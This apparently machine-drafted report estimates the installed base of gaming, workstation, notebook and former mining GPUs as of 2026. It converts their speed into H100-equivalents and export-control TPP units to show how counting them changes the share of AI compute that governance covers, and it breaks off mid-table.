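# Consumer and gaming GPUs in estimates of global AI compute

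## What is being counted, and in what units

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies first built GPUs to draw images for video games, and the same kind of chip later became the main hardware for artificial intelligence (AI). The better-known part of the world's computing power for AI, usually shortened to "compute", is in data-center accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100, which companies buy to train and run AI models. The other part is in graphics cards in homes, offices and internet cafés. People bought these cards to play games, edit film or mine cryptocurrency, but the cards can do much of the same arithmetic as the accelerators.

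Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on overseeing compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that authorities can count chips, find large clusters of them and keep them from particular users, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. Estimates of how much of the world's compute such proposals would cover vary widely depending on what is counted.

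*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips and has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. Even among data-center chips, then, the share that is known depends heavily on whether they are counted by location or by owner. Both percentages leave out consumer GPUs, the graphics processors sold for PCs. Koopmanschap and Barten put these outside their scope and leave open whether they could be used to break an international agreement. Including them would enlarge the total, and that change in counting alone could make a world that had looked mostly governed look largely ungoverned.

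### Why graphics chips run neural networks

To draw one frame of a game, a computer has to work out the color of millions of pixels, and it can do most of that work for each pixel without waiting for the others. A GPU therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units, in groups that each apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern design to 2006, when NVIDIA replaced separate circuits for different drawing jobs with one type of core that could handle a broader range of operations.

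A neural network is a set of large grids of numbers, called weights, and most of the work of running it is multiplying those grids by other grids and adding up the results. The multiplications can be done at the same time, as the calculations for pixels can, so GPUs suit neural networks too. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, which Sastry and colleagues treat as the start of the deep learning era.

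In 2017 NVIDIA added the Tensor core, a part made for AI calculations. An older general-purpose core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each of the first Tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in a single tick, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Gaming cards also have Tensor cores, for use in games. According to NVIDIA's architecture document for its RTX 50 series, the company's graphics software now uses neural networks to generate most of the pixels a player sees. Gamers therefore pay for AI hardware with every new generation of cards, even if they never run a language model.

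### Which products are in the count

Gaming and workstation cards often use the same chip but sell at different prices. NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025, the GeForce RTX 5090, uses a chip called GB202, as does the professional NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition. The RTX 5090 has 170 of the full GB202's 192 groups of cores switched on. Most former mining cards are gaming models that were used to mine cryptocurrency for some years and then passed to a new owner or put in storage. They differ from other gaming cards more in age and wear than in design.

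Data-center accelerators differ from consumer GPUs less in arithmetic speed than in memory and, above all, the links between chips. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the standard H100, readable at 3.35 terabytes per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, readable at about 1.8 terabytes per second. Relative to arithmetic speed, the two chips' memory figures are not far apart. But the H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips over a dedicated connection, while the RTX 5090 has only the standard PCI Express slot, which carries 128 gigabytes per second.

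Which chips count as "AI chips" is partly a matter of convention. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term for high-end, data-center-grade chips aimed at AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. It also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU with little available information, to zero. US export rules depend partly on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. These criteria are reasonable, but they sort chips largely by intended buyer, which does not determine what a chip can compute.

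This count includes desktop cards and the separate GPUs inside notebooks. Notebook GPUs need some care because their names make them seem more powerful than they are. According to the specification database *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, the notebook "RTX 5090" uses a smaller chip than the desktop card of the same name and has 10,496 general-purpose cores instead of 21,760.

Some other devices sit on the border, and the count leaves them out:

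- Game consoles contain capable graphics chips, but, as Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out, their makers configure them so that running arbitrary software is difficult.
- Phones overheat or drain their batteries if they run at full speed for long.
- Integrated graphics, built into a PC's main processor, usually has to share the computer's ordinary memory, which is far slower than a graphics card's own.

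### From a specification sheet to common units

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does in a second. Rules about AI models often set limits in FLOP, the total number of operations used in training, while a stock of hardware has a speed in FLOP/s. Multiplying speed by running time gives the total, so a chip running at 838 trillion FLOP/s for a day does about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

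The RTX 5090 has a general-purpose speed of 104.8 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers (FP32), because its 21,760 cores each do two operations per clock cycle and run at 2.407 billion cycles per second. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is 32 times as much. Readers need to know which operations the larger figure counts before they can compare it with another chip's.

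The first adjustment removes a doubling from the advertised speed. Since 2020, NVIDIA's Tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two in every four neighboring numbers are zero, and NVIDIA states double the speed for that case. Many real networks do not fit that pattern, so the safer figure is the dense peak of 1,676 trillion operations per second, which excludes the doubling.

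The count also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. The 1,676 trillion applies to 4-bit numbers (FP4), which are coarse. With 8 bits per number, the card does half as many operations, 838 trillion per second. Mixing formats can badly distort a comparison. The advertised figure for the RTX 5090 is about two and a half times the 1,321 trillion of its predecessor, the RTX 4090, but the older figure is for 8-bit numbers. When both cards use the same format, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the gain at 27%.

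The H100 needs the same treatment. NVIDIA's table gives it 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet explains that the figure is half as high without the zero-skipping feature. That leaves 1,979 trillion, which is the yardstick for the unit called the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

838 ÷ 1,979 = 0.42 H100e for one RTX 5090.

Epoch AI uses this unit because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It measures performance in 8-bit formats because it believes they are now common both for running models and for training them at the major labs. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specification sheet. The difference is probably larger for consumer cards than for the chips the unit was designed for.

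US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because datasheets count each step as two operations. The definition takes dense figures only and, where a chip supports several formats, the format that gives the highest result. For the RTX 5090 the 838 trillion 8-bit operations are 419 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so:

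2 × 419 × 8 = 6,704 TPP.

The 4-bit figure gives the same TPP, since 1,676 × 4 is also 6,704. TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. For the same reason, H100e and TPP give mostly the same ratios between chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 6,704 is 42% of that. The table below applies both conversions to several desktop cards, using NVIDIA's published speeds.

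| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 162.5 | 0.08 | 1,300 |
| RTX 5070 | 246.9 | 0.12 | 1,975 |
| RTX 3090 | 284.7 | 0.14 | 2,278 |
| RTX 5080 | 450.2 | 0.23 | 3,602 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 0.33 | 5,285 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 0.42 | 6,704 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 |

The RTX 5090's value of 0.42 H100e is based on a speed of 838 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which the card reaches only when it keeps running totals in 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the speed drops to 419 trillion and the card is worth 0.21 H100e. NVIDIA associates 32-bit totals with training in its account of the first Tensor cores. Its table for the H100 gives a single FP8 speed, with no separate figures for 16-bit and 32-bit totals. The 0.42 is therefore best read as an upper limit, and 0.21 is probably the fairer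 guide to training.

How strong consumer cards look also depends on which data-center GPU they are compared with. Aarne and Petrie wrote that NVIDIA's leading gaming GPUs were "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-center ones, which is defensible if the comparison is with the H100. But Del Sozzo and colleagues put the best data-center GPU of 2025, the B300, at 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, which differs from the H100 mainly in its memory. An RTX 5090 has about an eighth of the B300's TPP.

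### Training, fine-tuning and inference

During training, a model learns as a computer runs through a vast amount of data and adjusts the model's weights. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing an AI system. Fine-tuning further adjusts a trained model, generally on far less data, for instance to teach it a specialty or change how it responds. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. A single answer takes little computing, though a popular service may run many copies of the model at once.

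Training AI models and running them put different demands on a machine. A gaming card that runs a small model well enough to answer questions may be useless for training a large one, so a single figure for "consumer AI compute" doesn't show how much of the hardware is suitable for each use.

### Coverage share

The coverage share of a set of rules is the compute the rules cover divided by all the compute counted. If data centers hold 100 units and the rules cover 90 of them, the share is 90%. Including 20 units of consumer cards that no rule covers lowers the share to 75%, and including 100 units lowers it to 45%. Published totals generally leave out consumer cards. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts only dedicated AI accelerators in its estimate of more than 15 million H100e of cumulative capacity.

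"Ungoverned" here describes compute to which no registration, reporting duty, export license or on-chip control applies. Ordinary law, such as the law against fraud, still binds the owner. The label can vary between cards of the same model. For example, a card that needs a license to leave a country may face no AI-specific rule once a shop there has sold it to a local customer. A coverage share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules it refers to.

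Installed speed is also only an upper limit on what anyone could do with these cards. For a given task, the estimate is a product:

usable compute = number of cards × speed per card × fraction of that speed the task can use.

A million RTX 5090s would amount to about 423,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) on paper. If a task could use only a tenth of that speed, the cards would contribute about 42,000 H100e, and if it needed a model too large for them to handle, they would contribute nothing. Data-center chips also lose speed to idle time and waiting, so a fair estimate of the gaming cards' share has to discount both kinds of chip. Because the estimate multiplies three terms, an error of a factor of two in each could make the result wrong by a factor of eight.

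## How many gaming, workstation and former mining cards exist

Nobody registers graphics cards, so an estimate of how many are in use has to start from sales. The method is to take the cards shipped each year, multiply by the fraction still working, and add up the years:

installed base = sum over years of (cards shipped that year × fraction still in use).

The main public record of sales comes from Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm that has tracked shipments of add-in boards every quarter since 1987. Add-in boards are the cards that plug into desktop PCs and workstations, so notebook GPUs need a separate estimate. Dow, in *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market*, puts the total number of boards shipped from 1981 to the end of 2020 at 2.08 billion. Most of those are surely scrap by now, but it is hard to tell how many of the recent ones are.

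The count below starts in 2019. NVIDIA first put Tensor cores into gaming cards in late 2018, with its RTX line, and by the third quarter of 2019 that line brought in 66% of the company's gaming revenue, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Global Q3 '19 Add-In Board Market Soars* (2019). Including older cards, many of which are still used for gaming, would add many units but very little AI computing capacity.

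### Shipments since 2019

Annual totals exist for three of the years. Jon Peddie Research's *Add-in board unit sales continue to grow* gives 42 million boards for 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low* uses the same firm's data and reports 49.15 million for 2021 and 37.86 million for 2022.

Totals for the other years have to be estimated from quarterly figures, and the 2019 total is the least certain. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.8 million boards in the last quarter of 2018. Dow reported in *Global add-in board market soars in Q4 ’19 led by AMD* that the figure for the last quarter of 2019 was 33.4% higher than a year earlier and 12.2% higher than in the previous quarter. The third quarter of 2019 was 42.2% above the second. These figures imply 7.4, 10.5 and 11.7 million boards for the last three quarters of 2019. If the missing first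 quarter was close to the last quarter of 2018, the 2019 total is about 38 million.

TechPowerUp reports 18.2 million boards in the first half of 2024, 46% more than a year earlier, which implies about 12.5 million in the first half of 2023. It reports 8.9 million for the third quarter of 2023 and 8.1 million for the third quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly* gives 9.5 million for the fourth quarter of 2023 and 8.4 million for the fourth quarter of 2024.

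Sales then recovered. Jon Peddie Research's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025) reports 9.2 million boards for the first quarter of 2025, and GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’25 AIB market report* (2025) reports 11.6 million for the second. Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) reports 12.0 million for the third, and I-Connect007 reports 11.5 million for the fourth. These add up to 44.3 million for the year.

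Shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 add 35.5 million graphics add-in boards. Peddie (2026) reports 11.8 million for the first quarter (*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*), 12.5 million for the second (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*) and 11.2 million for the third (*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*).

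NVIDIA made most of these boards. It sold 30.34 million of the 37.86 million boards sold in 2022. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* puts its share in the latest quarter at roughly 89%, with AMD at about 9% and Intel at about 2%.

The figures are a research firm's estimates, and they don't always agree. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reports that desktop board shipments fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, while the firm's board release a week later gives a fall of 9.9%. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) cautions about the quality of the data and notes that shipped cards have not necessarily been sold, so some of the newest cards in the count are still on shelves. These errors probably come to a few percent of a year's total, much less than the uncertainty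 about how long cards last.

### How many are still in use

There seems to be no published measurement of how fast graphics cards leave use. The simplest assumption is that a fixed fraction of the surviving cards breaks, is put away or is thrown out each year. At a loss of 10% a year, half the cards are gone after about six and a half years, which fits a card that a gamer keeps for four years or so and a second owner then uses until it fails. A loss of 20% a year halves the stock in about three years, which looks too pessimistic for a product with a busy second-hand market. At 5% a year, the stock takes more than 13 years to halve, which looks too optimistic.

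The table applies all three rates, counting cards from 2026 as new. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Boards shipped | In use, 20% lost a year | In use, 10% lost a year | In use, 5% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 18.2 | 26.5 |
| 2020 | 42.0 | 11.0 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| 2021 | 49.2 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 38.1 |
| 2022 | 37.9 | 15.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 26.5 |
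| 2024 | 34.7 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 31.3 |
| 2025 | 44.3 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| 2026, to September | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Total | 312.5 | about 160 | about 220 | about 262 |

A fourfold difference in the loss rate changes the total by a factor of only 1.6. Over a third of the boards in the table shipped in 2024 or later, and most of those would still be working under almost any reasonable assumption. The rate matters a lot for cards from 2019 to 2021, which are also slower.

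Sales figures can be misleading about how many old cards go out of use, because a new card often goes into a PC that already had one. In the second quarter of 2026, PC makers shipped only about 14 million desktop PCs, against 12.5 million boards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, this means that most of the boards went to gamers buying at retail. After such an upgrade, the old card may be given to a relative, sold on an auction site or put in a cupboard. It leaves the installed base only if it is put away.

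### Why the published "installed base" is a different number

Jon Peddie Research publishes an installed base of its own, and it would be convenient to use that instead. But the figure has moved a lot in two years:

| Quarter the release covers | Forecast runs to | Forecast yearly change in shipments | "Installed base" at the end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 2028 | -6.0% | 119 |
| Q4 2024 | 2028 | -4.3% | 119 |
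| Q1 2025 | 2028 | -10.3% | 130 |
| Q2 2025 | 2028 | -5.4% | 163 |
| Q3 2025 | 2029 | -0.7% | 152 |
| Q4 2025 | 2029 | -5.9% | 172 |
| Q1 2026 | 2029 | -3.3% | 183 |
| Q2 2026 | 2030 | -2.5% | 193 |

The earliest of these, Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024), gives a figure of 119 million boards that looks much more like total sales over the forecast period than the number in use at the end of 2028. The release forecasts that shipments will fall by 6% a year. Starting from 34.7 million boards in 2024, that gives 32.6, 30.7, 28.8 and 27.1 million over the next four years, or 119 million in total. For 119 million to be the number in use at the end of 2028, every card sold before 2025 would have to be out of use by then, and every card sold later would have to be still in use.

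Two of the later figures also fit five years of sales. If shipments decline smoothly from 44.3 million in 2025 to the level the forecast implies for 2029, they total 172 million using the growth rate in the Q4 2025 release and 182 million using the rate in the Q1 2026 release. The published figures are 172 and 183 million. The 193 million for 2030 fits loosely, since a smooth path from 2026 to 2030 would give about 205 million. The 152 million does not fit, and it is also lower than the forecast from three months earlier, even though its period is a year longer and its growth rate is higher.

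On this reading, two changes explain most of the rise from 119 to 193 million. The forecast period grew from four years to five, which adds 30 to 40 million boards. The firm also raised its sales forecast after 44.3 million boards sold in 2025, far more than the about 33 million implied by the 2024 forecast. Neither change is much evidence of how many old cards still work. The wording of the releases has probably added to the confusion. Dow's release covering the end of 2020 forecasts "a total of 43 million units at the end of the forecast period" in 2025, where 43 million is plainly a single year's shipments.

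Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* forecasts an even larger installed base of 2,995 million GPUs by 2029, but that includes integrated graphics. The forecast share of PCs with a separate GPU can't be used to turn this total into a card count, because it fell from 25% in that release to 12% two quarters later in Peddie's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*.

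### Notebooks and workstations

Jon Peddie Research does not publish a count of notebook GPUs, so it has to be inferred from total sales. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA sold around 20 million discrete GPUs in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting the 12.5 million desktop boards leaves about 7.5 million for notebooks.

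The firm's percentage changes also give estimates for the neighboring quarters. Total discrete shipments rose 12.2% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and then fell 8.4% in the third, so notebooks accounted for about 6.0 million and 7.1 million in those two quarters. The same arithmetic on the year-on-year changes gives 5.9 million for the second quarter of 2025 and 8.6 million for the third. The average is about 7 million a quarter, or 28 million a year.

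All five numbers depend on one rough estimate. If the true total for the second quarter was 18 million instead of 20 million, the notebook figure for that quarter drops by more than 25%. *Chips* (2023), a blog's repost of a Tom's Hardware story, provides some independent support. It puts shipments in the third quarter of 2022 at about 6.9 million desktop boards and a similar number of notebook GPUs. It also reports that discrete shipments had fallen 42% in a year, which implies around 11 million notebook GPUs in the third quarter of 2021, at the height of the pandemic boom. So 7 million a quarter is a fair average for quiet periods and probably low for 2020 and 2021.

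Notebook GPUs are likely to leave use faster than desktop cards because they are soldered in, so they are lost when the screen, hinge or battery fails and can't be resold separately. If 7 million have entered use each quarter since 2019 and 15% leave use each year, about 129 million would be in use now. A low case of 6 million a quarter and a 25% annual loss gives 80 million, and a high case of 8 million and 10% gives 174 million. Many of these are entry-level parts, some without Tensor cores, so notebook GPUs make up a smaller share of total speed than of total units.

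The table of shipments already includes workstation cards, so they need no separate line. Dow's release lists the machines that use add-in boards as desktop PCs, workstations, servers, rendering systems, mining farms and scientific instruments. Mobile workstations belong with the notebooks. The public releases do not count workstation cards separately, though separate figures would be useful because these cards often have much more memory than gaming cards with the same chip. Since Dow's list includes servers, the totals may also include some data-center hardware. For recent years the amount looks minor, because Peddie estimates data-center GPUs separately, at 3.75 million in the third quarter of 2026, and leaves them out of the PC total.

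### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centers have taken a growing share of the world's memory production, and graphics cards need memory too. Prices rose through the year, but shipments still grew to 24.3 million boards in the first half, from 20.8 million in the first half of 2025. The second quarter was the best since early 2022. Peddie suggests that consumers hurried to buy before prices went higher, and that the war in Iran added to the pressure.

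Graphics board shipments usually rise 13.6% in the third quarter, but in 2026 they fell 9.9%, according to Peddie (2026) in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. He attributes the fall to prices higher than many buyers would pay, purchases that gamers and system builders had already brought forward, low inventories at PC makers, tighter GPU supply and a lack of new products. Shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were still about 8% higher than in the same months of 2025.

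The larger effect is probably still to come. The firm now expects shipments to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, or 9.1% a year. A steady decline at that rate would put 2026 at about 41 million, but 35.5 million boards had already shipped by September, so last-quarter shipments would have to drop to around 5 million. More likely, most of the decline will come in 2027 and 2028. High prices for new cards also give people a reason to keep and repair old ones, so the installed base should shrink by less than the sales figures suggest.

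### How many GPUs mined Ethereum

Until September 15, 2022, people used computers, mainly with GPUs, to guess at very large numbers for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A correct guess added the next batch of transactions to the ledger and earned a reward. A change known as the Merge ended this process and made the graphics cards used for it redundant in one day.

The size of the fleet follows from a division:

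number of GPUs = guesses per second by the whole network ÷ guesses per second by a typical card.

The first term is the network's hash rate, in trillions of guesses per second (TH/s). Analysts can't measure it directly, but they can infer it from the difficulty of the network's puzzle, which the network adjusted to the amount of hardware at work. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, quotes 643 TH/s for May 20, 2021. He also estimates that the network's power draw peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on May 13, 2022. Subtracting his allowances for cooling, grid losses, power supplies and other components leaves about 2.5 gigawatts for the GPUs. At his efficiency figure for the time of the Merge, 0.48 million guesses per second (MH/s) per watt, that power corresponds to about 1,190 TH/s.

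By September the currency had lost much of its value and some miners had already stopped, so 900 TH/s, about three-quarters of the peak, is a reasonable working figure for the last days.

McDonald finds a median of 109 watts per card in over 9,000 benchmarks that miners submitted. At 0.48 MH/s per watt, a typical card makes 52 million guesses a second (52 MH/s), so 900 TH/s would take about 17 million cards.

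That estimate is probably somewhat low, because people tend to benchmark newer cards. McDonald found an efficiency of 0.38 MH/s per watt among machines working in one mining pool in late 2021, and statistics from the mining software HiveOS gave 0.337. At those efficiencies, a 109-watt card makes 41 or 37 million guesses a second, which raises the fleet estimate to 22 or 25 million cards. However, some of the hash rate came from machines built only for mining, and one unit of a common type did the work of about seven typical cards. If such machines supplied 15% of the total, the first estimate drops to 15 million. A range of 15 to 25 million GPUs, with a central value of 20 million, covers these cases. The fleet at the May peak was about a third larger.

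A purchase by the mining company Hut 8 provides a rough check on the assumed speeds per card. In 2021 it spent $30 million on GPUs with a combined speed of 1.6 TH/s. McDonald takes this to be 20,000 to 60,000 cards, which works out to between 27 and 80 MH/s each. The assumed speeds fall within that range.

Sales data offer another check. *700000 GPUs shipped to miners first three months 2021* (2021) reports a Jon Peddie Research estimate that 25% of the boards shipped in the first quarter of 2021 went to miners and speculators. The article equates this with roughly 700,000 cards, which cannot be right for the whole market, since 25% of all boards shipped that quarter would be nearly 3 million. But the percentage is plausible. Between May 2021 and May 2022 the network grew by about 540 TH/s, equivalent to some 10 million typical cards, while manufacturers shipped about 50 million boards. If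 all the growth came from new cards, miners took about a fifth of the supply. Miners had already bought over 3 million boards in 2017, according to CGW's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018).

### Where the mining cards went

No public count shows where the mining cards went after the Merge, so we can only judge which outcomes could account for millions of them.

Many former mining cards may well have been resold to gamers. The cards that HiveOS reported most often were ordinary gaming models that any gamer could use. The RTX 3070 made up 17% of the NVIDIA cards, and the Radeon RX 580 made up a third of the AMD cards. Shipments of new boards roughly halved between the first and third quarters of 2022, from 13.4 million to about 6.8 million. Jon Peddie, quoted in Display Daily (2022), blamed excess stock after the mining crash and the end of the work-from-home boom. Many cheap used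 cards on the market would also have reduced sales of new ones, so the drop is consistent with large-scale resale but doesn't prove it.

Other coins could support only some of the mining cards. Ethereum Classic and several smaller currencies still rewarded GPU mining, but the total reward on each did not rise with the number of cards, so each added card reduced the earnings of the others. Miners who paid normal electricity prices would not have stayed profitable for long.

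Some former mining cards also went to AI hosting. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began as an Ethereum miner, though it built its AI business mainly on data-center accelerators. A typical mining rig held about six cards and little other hardware, so it needs a good deal of new equipment before it can do much AI work.

Older cards are the most likely to have been scrapped. The RX 580, released in 2017, made up about 15% of all GPUs in the HiveOS data. It has no matrix hardware, so losing a few million of them makes little difference to AI compute.

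Mining-only cards were harder to resell than gaming cards. NVIDIA announced its CMP line of mining cards in early 2021, just before the RTX 3060 launched, to steer miners away from its gaming cards. CMP cards have no display outputs, so a gamer cannot simply plug in a monitor. After the Merge, owners could sell them only to other miners or to people who wanted them for computing. There is no good public figure for how many NVIDIA made, but the mining data contains mostly gaming models, which suggests that CMP cards were a small part of the mining fleet.

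### Why mining cards must not be added again

The central desktop total of 220 million cards already includes most of the 20 million mining cards, so adding them separately would inflate it by about 9%. Jon Peddie Research counts mining farms among the buyers in its definition of the add-in board market, and CGW's *Graphics Add-In Board Market Shows Double-Digit Growth Year to Year* repeats that definition for the third quarter of 2021, in the middle of the mining boom. A card that went from the factory to a mining farm was therefore included in the shipment figures. If the miner resold it in 2022, the number of cards stayed the same.

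Mining can still affect the count by wearing cards out. Suppose that miners' 20 million cards all shipped in 2021 and that hard use doubled their annual losses from 10% to 20%. About 6.6 million would survive in 2026 instead of 11.8 million. The difference of roughly 5 million is 2% of the desktop total, too little to justify a separate correction. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Shipments Grew Nearly 30% to 50 Million Units in 2021* (2022) says that nobody knows how many of that year's cards went to mining, but this uncertainty has little effect on the count.

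### The range

The low, central and high cases, in millions of units in use in late 2026, are:

| Type | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop and workstation boards | 160 | 220 | 262 |
| of which former Ethereum mining cards | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Notebook GPUs | 80 | 129 | 174 |
| Total | 240 | 349 | 436 |

The cards in the mining row are already counted in the row above, so they add nothing to the total. The estimate is based on the assumptions that miners' cards date from 2021 on average and wear out at the same rate as the other cards.

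The desktop figures are more reliable than the notebook figures because they are based on a long series of shipment data and one assumption about losses. The notebook figures are based on a single estimate of total sales and could be wrong by more than the table's range. The low case combines assumptions that all lower the total, and the high case combines assumptions that all raise it, so the true total is more likely to be near the middle, at about 350 million units, than at either end. A little over 60% of those units are desktop or workstation boards.

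## From cards to FLOP/s: why the total depends on the number format

On paper, the roughly 350 million consumer and workstation GPUs in use can do about 4.5 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to 23 million H100s. A low case gives 12 million and a high case 34 million. The total is the number of GPUs multiplied by the speed of each, but every card has a different speed for each number format. Depending on which speed is used, the same GPUs can be equivalent to fewer than 12 million H100s or to 90 million.

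### Several speeds for one card

The table below gives dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA publishes most of the GeForce figures in the appendices to its RTX 50 architecture paper, and a companion paper covers the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card. "Sums" means the running total a Tensor core keeps while it multiplies and adds. The figures for the B300, the best data-center GPU of 2025, are approximate.

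| Chip | FP32, general-purpose cores | FP16, 16-bit sums | FP16, 32-bit sums | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12.7 | 51 | 25 | 102 | none |
| RTX 3070 | 20.3 | 81.3 | 40.6 | 162.5 | none |
| RTX 4070 | 29.1 | 116.6 | 58.3 | 233.2 | none |
| RTX 5070 | 30.9 | 123.5 | 61.7 | 246.9 | 493.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 330.3 | 165.2 | 660.6 | none |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 419 | 209.5 | 838 | 1,676 |
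| RTX PRO 6000 | 126.0 | 503.8 | 503.8 | 1,007.6 | 2,015.2 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B300 | 75 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 |

For every GeForce card here, the 8-bit peak is eight times the general-purpose FP32 speed. That ratio has held for three generations, which makes it easy to fill in cards that NVIDIA's tables omit. A general-purpose core does two operations per clock cycle, so:

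8-bit peak = 16 × number of cores × clock speed.

The RTX 3060 has 3,584 cores and runs at 1.78 billion cycles per second, which gives 102 trillion.

Surveys of AI hardware are little help with consumer GPUs. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) compares more than a hundred accelerators by peak speed, usually in 8-bit integers or a 16-bit format. It includes NVIDIA's T4, a small data-center card with an 8-bit peak of about 130 trillion operations per second, but no GeForce cards, although an RTX 3070 is faster than a T4.

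The choice of unit matters even when comparing data-center chips such as the B300 and H100. The B300's 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, rather than the usual two. It therefore has about 3.5 times the H100's TPP but only about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed. An RTX 5090 has an eighth of the B300's TPP but 19% of its 8-bit speed.

### Cards without 8-bit floating point

Gaming cards gained FP8 with the Ada generation (RTX 40 series) and FP4 with Blackwell (RTX 50 series), according to NVIDIA's slides for the Hot Chips conference (NVIDIA, 2025). The RTX 30 cards can do 8-bit arithmetic only on integers (INT8). An FP8 number uses some of its bits as an exponent, so it can represent both very small and fairly large values. INT8 offers 256 evenly spaced values, and the software has to choose a scale that fits the data.

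Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* allows either format in its definition of the H100-equivalent, so the RTX 3070's 0.08 H100e is based on its INT8 speed. This is reasonable for inference, because a developer can convert a finished model's weights to INT8 in advance. Training in integers is harder, so an owner training on an RTX 3070 would normally use FP16 with 32-bit sums. In that format, the card does 40.6 trillion operations per second and the H100 does 989 trillion, which makes the card equal to 0.04 of an H100. If the H100 trains in FP8 while the RTX 3070 has to stay in FP16, the ratio drops to 0.02.

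A hardware count should still include cards without FP8, because they can do the arithmetic and the count should reflect what the hardware can do. Their lack of FP8 is a reason to discount them for particular jobs.

The GTX 1650, still common among gamers, has no Tensor cores and performs about 3 trillion FP32 operations per second. Its general-purpose cores can process four 8-bit integers at a time, so the sum below counts each card without Tensor cores at a nominal 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Using 5 or 15 trillion instead would hardly change the total.

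### Which cards gamers own

The best public evidence on the mix of GPU models is the monthly hardware survey of Steam, Valve's PC game store. According to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, the RTX 5070 was the most common GPU in the November 2026 survey, with 3.68% of systems, followed by the RTX 3060 with 3.57%. Even the most common models have small shares, so an average of FLOP/s per card has to include many models.

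The table below adds shares from three earlier surveys. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* reports the July 2026 shares. The November 2025 shares are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* and Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey*. The October 2025 shares are from *The most popular graphics cards have been revealed*.

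| Desktop card | Share of surveyed systems | Survey | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion per second) |
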